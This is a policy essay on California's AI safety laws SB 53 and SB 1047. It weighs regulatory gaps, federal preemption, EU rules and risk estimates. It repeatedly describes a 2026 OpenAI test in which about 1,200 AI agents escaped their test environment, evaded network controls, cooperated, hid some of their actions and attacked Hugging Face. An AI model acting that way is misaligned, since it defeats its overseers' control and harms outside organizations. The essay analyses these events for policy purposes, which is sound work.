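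OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Pointing to other labs might have helped OpenAI under SB 1047, which compared a developer with its competitors, but it helps less against a claim of deception, since a company can mislead people about a problem that every lab has.

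The laws Bonta chose cover conduct and remedies that SB 53 does not. His central complaint is that OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough safeguards, and SB 53 makes that illegal only if the company's own framework promised those safeguards. The act's ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, while the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices generally. SB 53 also has no provision for surrendering profits.

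This does not prove that OpenAI complied with SB 53, since prosecutors may have preferred older laws with larger remedies. The act requires a company's framework to describe how the company manages the risk of models "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework and did not carry it out, it broke the law whether or not it had to report the attack.

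One allegation is also awkward for the state. Bonta says that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", yet SB 53, California's transparency law for AI developers, had by then been in force for more than ten months. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, published six days before the suit, also concluded that California still needed to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

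### Would the earlier bill have prevented it?

Just after the attack, Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. He later told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", citing several provisions of the bill that the attack could have triggered. Nathan Calvin, whose former employer sponsored the bill, said it would have required companies to take additional measures to prevent this kind of loss of control.

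Wiener is right that SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's conduct, in the sense that the bill's audit, shutdown and care requirements would have applied. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have been found in violation, and whether the bill would have stopped the attack is a separate question.

His opponents mostly answered a different point. Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representative Ro Khanna did not regret opposing SB 1047 and said that the federal government should regulate the training methods behind the attack.

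A stronger reply would be that no statute could have prevented the escape. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, gave this view some support by telling KQED that models breaking through the infrastructure around them are "a really difficult problem to defend against". The agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. A law requiring reasonable security cannot make a company repair a flaw that nobody has found.

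That reply explains how the agents escaped better than it explains why they remained free. OpenAI could have turned on monitors it already had, and stopped a test after staff traced suspicious activity to it, without knowing about every flaw. SB 1047 would have given the company stronger reasons to do both, although OpenAI could still have written a weak shutdown condition or misjudged the June alert. If OpenAI's protocol had required staff to stop any test in which agents got around their network controls, the test would have ended on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

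## Whether a weaker law that passed was worth the omissions

SB 1047 could have changed OpenAI's decisions in June 2026 only if it had been in force, and it never was. The political case for SB 53 begins there. A modest law that companies must obey protects people better than a strict bill that died on the governor's desk. But anyone who defends the trade has to believe at least one of these claims:

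- SB 1047's main provisions could not have become law.
- California can strengthen a transparency law later, in time to matter.
- Laws elsewhere do much of what SB 53 leaves out.
- The risk of an AI catastrophe is low or distant, so California lost little by waiting.

If nothing stronger than SB 53 could have passed, the compromise gave up nothing California could have had, which settles the question. Otherwise, its defenders have to argue that later amendments or other governments will make up for the omissions, or that the risk is small.

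### Could anything stronger have passed?

Newsom's veto ended SB 1047 as a whole. An override takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate's final vote had been large enough, but the Assembly's fell several votes short of the 54 needed, and the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organizations had registered their opposition. Their objections differed. Open-source developers worried about the shutdown duty, the Chamber of Commerce disliked the customer checks, and Anthropic at first opposed state enforcement before any harm had occurred.

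Supporters could have bypassed the governor with a ballot initiative, which California's voters can pass into law and he cannot veto. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes one such proposal, which would create an independent commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". But a statewide campaign is very expensive, and Meta had launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on politics, to resist regulation.

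SB 1047 could not have become law in 2024, but that doesn't show that SB 53 had to leave out everything it did. The July 2025 draft still contained audits, a $10 million fine and protection for contractors. The final bill passed the Assembly with at least 16 votes more than the 41 it needed, so the legislature was probably not the main obstacle to keeping them.

Governor Newsom may have been the obstacle to a stronger law. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, and why, his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Outsiders therefore can't tell which cuts were needed to get Newsom's signature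 and which were made only because a lobbyist asked for them.

There were decent reasons not to assume the governor would sign SB 53. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had reported that the AI industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. Among the large developers, only Anthropic publicly supported the bill. Encode, one of its sponsors, presented reporting and whistleblower protection as measures that people who disagree about much else in AI policy could accept. The governor had already vetoed one AI safety bill and might well have vetoed a second if the industry had united against it.

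Still, the small provisions probably did not all threaten the bill. For example, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read a company's unredacted safety plan, and SB 53 does not. The Chamber of Commerce fought over redactions and argued that no disclosure would be better than redactions a company had to explain. But nothing public shows that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 over this provision.

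The politics then changed faster than either side had expected. On September 18, 2026, Newsom asked for advice on several ideas from the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he was responding to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The R Street Institute's free-market critique, *California's AI Contradiction*, had already accused him of abandoning his veto message's standard of evidence when he signed an earlier AI order in March. If that is right, he vetoed the bill less on principle than because of how the situation looked in 2024.

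Anthropic also changed its position, first asking for major changes to SB 1047, then cautiously supporting it, and later backing SB 53. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and Kuang reports that several industry leaders endorsed the call. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went further than SB 1047 had, proposing mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training.

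The industry has not come to accept regulation, though. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that in late September, top AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight. Executives can sincerely want a slowdown that applies to everyone and still fight a California law that restricts their own companies.

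SB 1047 as a whole could not have become law in 2024, but some of its less burdensome parts might have in 2025, and a law stronger than SB 53 could probably have passed by late 2026.

### Strengthening the law later

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy". The idea is that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the state should first make companies report what they find and then write rules based on those findings. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes the underlying dilemma, in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and says it should not be the last.

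The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, since the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A fixed list of safety tests written in 2024 would look fairly silly by now. (SB 1047 contained no such list, which weakens this as an argument against the duty of reasonable care.)

Newsom's September order, Executive Order N-9-26, is the best evidence that California can build on SB 53. The Governor of California told the Government Operations Agency to advise him by November 16 on whether four changes to state law were feasible and would work:

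- large frontier developers would have to let independent verification organizations work inside their labs and audit them periodically;
- independent reviewers would verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an outside body would keep checking that it worked;
- companies would have to report a wider range of loss-of-control incidents, including the kinds that had just happened.

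None of this put a duty on any developer. The order asked for recommendations and, under its last paragraph, creates no right enforceable in court. The order also set 2027 deadlines for the state to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditing.

The agency's recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than the order. According to the Governor of California, the state itself should set baseline safety standards, and companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would fix the central weakness of SB 53, which lets each company choose its own standard.

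Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, gives more detail. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licenses, and might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a Senate hearing in October that this matters because auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them.

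The recommendations would therefore restore three of SB 1047's main ideas, often in stronger form: an outside standard, a shutdown capability and independent audits. Neither the governor's summary nor the CalMatters story mentions larger fines or customer checks by operators of computing clusters.

Senator Josh Becker introduced a first bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7. It would limit the computing power used for recursive self-improvement. The San Francisco Focal reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power they use for safety and how much for new capabilities. Independent evaluators would check the figures. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

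The Office of Emergency Services might have to look for alternatives with the companies before using its power to intervene. The San Francisco Focal adds that the office could make developers use a share of their computing power to reduce risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor the bill. Becker said he was still working out what the independent evaluation would cost.

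Becker's act targets self-improvement, so it would not restore SB 1047. A company could obey all of the act's limits and still release a model that helps amateurs make a nerve agent. But two years earlier, no California governor or attorney general was proposing to ration a company's computing power, so the state has clearly not treated SB 53 as its final step in regulating AI.

It is less clear that SB 53 deserves the credit. The law was supposed to generate evidence, but it had little to do with the evidence that changed people's minds. The September order cites apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons, and agents that hacked other companies. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the victim announced it and OpenAI then admitted responsibility. The state office that receives SB 53's reports said the attack fell below the reporting threshold.

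Wiener had more or less predicted this. At a hearing in September 2025, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked him how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. He replied that if the state did nothing and "something goes badly awry, there will be a strong reaction". Something did go wrong, and the reaction was strong. But it was luck that nobody got hurt, and a plan to strengthen the law after the first bad accident works only if that accident is small.

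SB 53 does make the next law easier to write. The definitions already exist, and an agency already receives reports. The September order could refer to "large frontier developers" and everyone would know which companies it meant.

### The cost of waiting

According to Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a California bill ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes. A bill introduced in December 2026 and passed in summer 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency clause can make a bill take effect sooner, but it requires a two-thirds vote, the same share needed to override the SB 1047 veto in 2024.

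SB 1047's first duties would have started in January 2025, and its audits a year later. If the new bills follow the ordinary calendar, California will get a replacement for the shutdown duty three years late and one for the audits two years late.

AI capabilities can change a lot in three years. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR measured the longest tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that models could complete half the time. The limit was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours for public models by November 2026. METR estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

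If that continues, the figure will double about 3.6 times in the thirteen months from December 2026 to January 2028, a twelvefold increase. Models would then handle tasks of around 330 hours, or two months of full-time work. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear answers, so this projection doesn't cover everything a model could do. But it does mean that the rules lawmakers are writing for today's models will first apply to much more capable ones.

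Sponsors of the existing laws seem to recognize the problem. On September 3, 2026, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues appealed directly to the companies in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. Wiener, who signed the statement, had to appeal to them because SB 53 gives nobody the power to make a company slow down.

This delay counts against the compromise only for the cuts that Wiener could have refused without drawing a veto. If Newsom would have vetoed anything stronger in 2025, California was going to wait until at least 2027 for a stronger law whatever Wiener did, and SB 53 gave it a weaker one in the meantime.

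### Washington may get there first

Strengthening the law later also depends on California still being free to do so. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject. An early attempt to bar states from regulating AI for ten years failed in 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that, according to the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), threatened state laws, including those on frontier models.

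To cancel a state law, a president needs Congress to pass a statute or a court to strike the law down; an executive order is not enough. The administration has pursued both routes. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others, and Tech Jack Solutions reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress take authority over AI regulation from the states. Bonta has asked Congress to make any federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

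People cite the threat of federal preemption both to defend SB 53 and to criticize it. Defenders say a mild law gives Washington less reason to intervene. This has not worked very well, since the December 2025 order threatened frontier rules less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Critics say California should have passed its strongest provisions while it could. But a federal statute that overrode new state rules would probably override old ones too, so acting early would have gained only a few years of protection.

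Those years could still have mattered. If companies had spent 2025 and 2026 working with auditors and practicing shutdowns, some of that work would have outlasted the law that required it. Members of Congress would also have had evidence of what the rules cost, which they now have to guess.

California's budget is one tool that would be harder to preempt, because courts generally give a state more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) describes the March 2026 order in which Newsom asked state departments to propose new certifications for companies selling AI to the state. But the state's business is worth little to a company with billions of dollars in other revenue, so purchasing rules could not replace a ban on dangerous releases.

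### Do other laws fill the gaps?

New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws make minor additions to what California already requires.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the largest fine to $3 million and moved the text much closer to SB 53. The amended law keeps SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

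New York's experience is some of the best evidence for Wiener's caution. Its legislature passed a stronger bill, and the governor negotiated it down to roughly match California's law.

Illinois went further on one point by requiring an independent audit, a provision that SB 53 lost in September 2025. This weakens the argument that no state could have enacted an audit requirement, although Illinois acted later and has far fewer AI companies that might oppose one.

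The European Union's AI Act covers much more of what SB 53 omits. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators have been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

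A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles SB 1047's ban, except that each company defines "acceptable" for itself and a regulator rather than a jury reviews its judgment.

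The federal proposals are further from becoming law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Missing from SB 53 | European Union (in force) | New York and Illinois (enacted) | Federal (proposals only) |
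| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care and the ban on dangerous models | Duty to mitigate systemic risk | Safety plans, but no ban in New York | MONITOR Act: approval before release |
| Full shutdown | Regulators can make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No comparable duty | All three bills: power to block dangerous models |
| Third-party audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | Illinois only | SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies |
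| Know-your-customer rule | None | None | Remote Access Security Act: licenses for some foreign users |
| Harm-linked penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher, with no need for harm | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million | SAFE AI Act: liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. An American company that sells its model in Europe has a strong reason to meet the European standard, and it would be odd for it to run a less careful safety program for Californians using the same model.

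But the AI Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before anyone puts it on the market. European law therefore barely covers the internal research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, while SB 1047 would have imposed duties on its developer starting before training. A company can also now do a great deal with a powerful model internally before any regulator in Brussels has authority over it.

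No one listed in the table checks who rents enough chips to train a frontier model inside the United States. The federal bill on remote access concerns foreigners and is not law.

Other governments can also weaken their laws. California cannot stop the European Union from doing so under pressure from Washington, and Californians can't vote out a European commissioner. The claim that other laws fill the gaps is about half right. Europe now has an outside standard and serious fines for models on sale, but nobody has replaced SB 1047's duties on purely internal models or its customer checks.

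### How likely is a catastrophe?

People who agree on all of the above can still disagree about whether the trade was worth it, because they disagree about the risk. A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the risk.

Suppose a safety rule costs companies and the state $50 million a year in total, and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 5 percent. (That is 5 percent of the chance, so a 2 percent chance would fall to 1.9 percent.) The rule breaks even when

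chance × 5% × $100 billion = $50 million,

which gives a chance of 1 percent a year.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected saving per year | Saving minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $5 million | −$45 million |
| 1% | $50 million | $0 |
| 5% | $250 million | $200 million |

Going without the rule for three years saved $135 million if the chance is 0.1 percent, but cost $600 million if it is 5 percent.

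The answer also depends on how well the rule works and how much the disaster would cost. If the rule cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.5 percent, the break-even chance rises to 10 percent a year. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.1 percent a year.

A $100 billion disaster would be large but is not far-fetched. The US government estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which did not involve AI, caused about $10 billion in damage. A 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster ten times as costly is a guess, but not an especially alarmist one.

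The best-known case that the risk is modest is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the pace of change will depend on how quickly people and institutions adopt AI, which takes decades, rather than on how quickly models improve. In the meantime, they say, companies and governments can use ordinary safeguards such as monitoring, access limits and better cybersecurity. They favor policies that make society more resilient and reduce uncertainty, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 fits that description fairly well.

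Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose which goals such a system will have. They also argue that a system much smarter than people and with the wrong goals would win any conflict, and humanity would not get a second try. They want an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

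Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues make a less extreme case, without predicting doom, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argue that companies are racing to build autonomous systems while spending little on safety, that governments lack the means to prevent misuse or recklessness, and that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its overseers. They recommend that major developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

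The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is. It judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause one. The report appeared in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

That attack does not settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the agents stole some data, engineers cleaned up, and life went on, as it does after other hacks. A pessimist could reply that 1,200 agents got out of a sealed environment, cooperated, and hid some of what they did. Both descriptions are accurate. The strongest reason to move toward the pessimists' view is that METR, in its October review, judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models low mainly because of what the models could not yet do. That kind of safety declines as models improve,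 and METR's figures show them improving very fast.

### Would a skeptic's own numbers justify a rule?

For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), researchers asked forecasters in 2022 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 12 percent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 2 percent.

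Two percent spread over 78 years is about 0.027 percent a year, far below the 1 percent in the calculation above. But 10 percent of humanity is around 800 million people, so a 0.027 percent yearly chance of losing them comes to roughly 218,000 expected deaths a year. If a $50 million rule removed 5 percent of that risk, it would save about 11,000 expected lives a year at under $5,000 each, compared with the more than $13 million that the US Department of Transportation is willing to spend to save one life.

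A California law would surely remove less than 5 percent of a worldwide risk. But if it removed even one ten-thousandth of that risk, it would save about 22 expected lives a year at $2.3 million each, which is still worth the cost. On this reasoning, even the skeptical forecasters should have wanted the rule.

The same forecasters may also have been too relaxed about AI. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

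Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate the chance of human extinction by AI. They also have no well-tested theory of AI from which to derive it, of the kind astronomers use for asteroids. That leaves personal judgment, which they consider too arbitrary to justify government action.

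They have a point, because multiplying a tiny made-up probability by an enormous harm can justify almost anything, including rules that make matters worse. But a confident claim that the risk is negligible relies just as much on a made-up number, so someone who has no idea how likely the harm is can't defend the omissions by saying the chance is small.

One kind of pessimist also thinks California lost little. In a comment on Moses's overview, a reader called Raemon wrote that safety requirements did not interest them much because the next few models would not be the dangerous ones and the real need was to slow training down. Someone with this view sees SB 1047's audits and safety plans as a minor obstacle. So the people who regret the omissions most are those who think the danger is real and that ordinary law can reduce it.

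### Provisions cheap enough for both camps

A skeptic should still accept a rule that costs very little. The table below shows how much of the risk a provision would have to remove to pay for itself, again assuming a $100 billion disaster. The costs are rough assumptions: $200,000 a year for each of ten cluster operators, $1 million for each of five developers to practice shutdowns, and $3 million for each of those developers to host a six-person audit team.

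| Provision | Assumed yearly cost | Cut needed if the yearly chance is 0.1% | Cut needed if it is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney General can read the full safety plan | $0.5 million | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Clusters keep customer records | $2 million | 2% | 0.04% |
| Written shutdown conditions and regular drills | $5 million | 5% | 0.1% |
| Auditors check that developers keep their own promises | $15 million | 15% | 0.3% |
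| Ban that delays useful models | $1 billion | impossible | 20% |

Of the omitted provisions, state access to the full safety plan is the easiest to defend. The company has already written the document, and the state only needs someone to read it and keep it secure. The only apparent drawback, even for a skeptic, is a small risk of leaks.

Shutdown drills should also suit both camps. Although 5 percent is a lot to expect of them on the skeptic's numbers, they have benefits that don't depend on a risk of catastrophe. Being able to find and stop every copy of its model will help a company during an ordinary software failure, and a drill in 2026 might have turned up the stray version that OpenAI found only on July 29.

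The customer records cost little to keep, but as written the requirement would have missed thieves and anyone using slightly smaller clusters. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that the records would have removed 2 percent of the risk, though requiring operators to notify the state as well would add little to the cost.

Audits are the first point on which the camps disagree. To support audits, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent a year would need to believe that auditors could remove about a seventh of that risk. But even a skeptic has a reason to want the narrow audit, because SB 53, the law skeptics prefer, relies on companies keeping their promises and may not work without an audit.

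A fine that applies only after harm is cheap for a different reason. A company that never hurts anyone never pays it, so a skeptic who expects no disasters should expect it to cost almost nothing. Under SB 1047, a fairly small injury could have triggered the fine, so even that skeptic might have expected some cost, but a legislature could easily raise the threshold. It is hard to oppose such a fine on the grounds that it would ruin the industry while also maintaining that AI will not cause serious harm.

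The ban on dangerous models is the omission that divides people. If a court wrongly kept a safe and useful model off the market for a few months, the cost could easily reach $1 billion. At a 0.1 percent yearly chance, the expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year, so a ban with that cost would cost more than it saved even if it removed all the risk. At 5 percent, the ban would have to remove a fifth of the risk to break even, and a pessimist might well believe it would.
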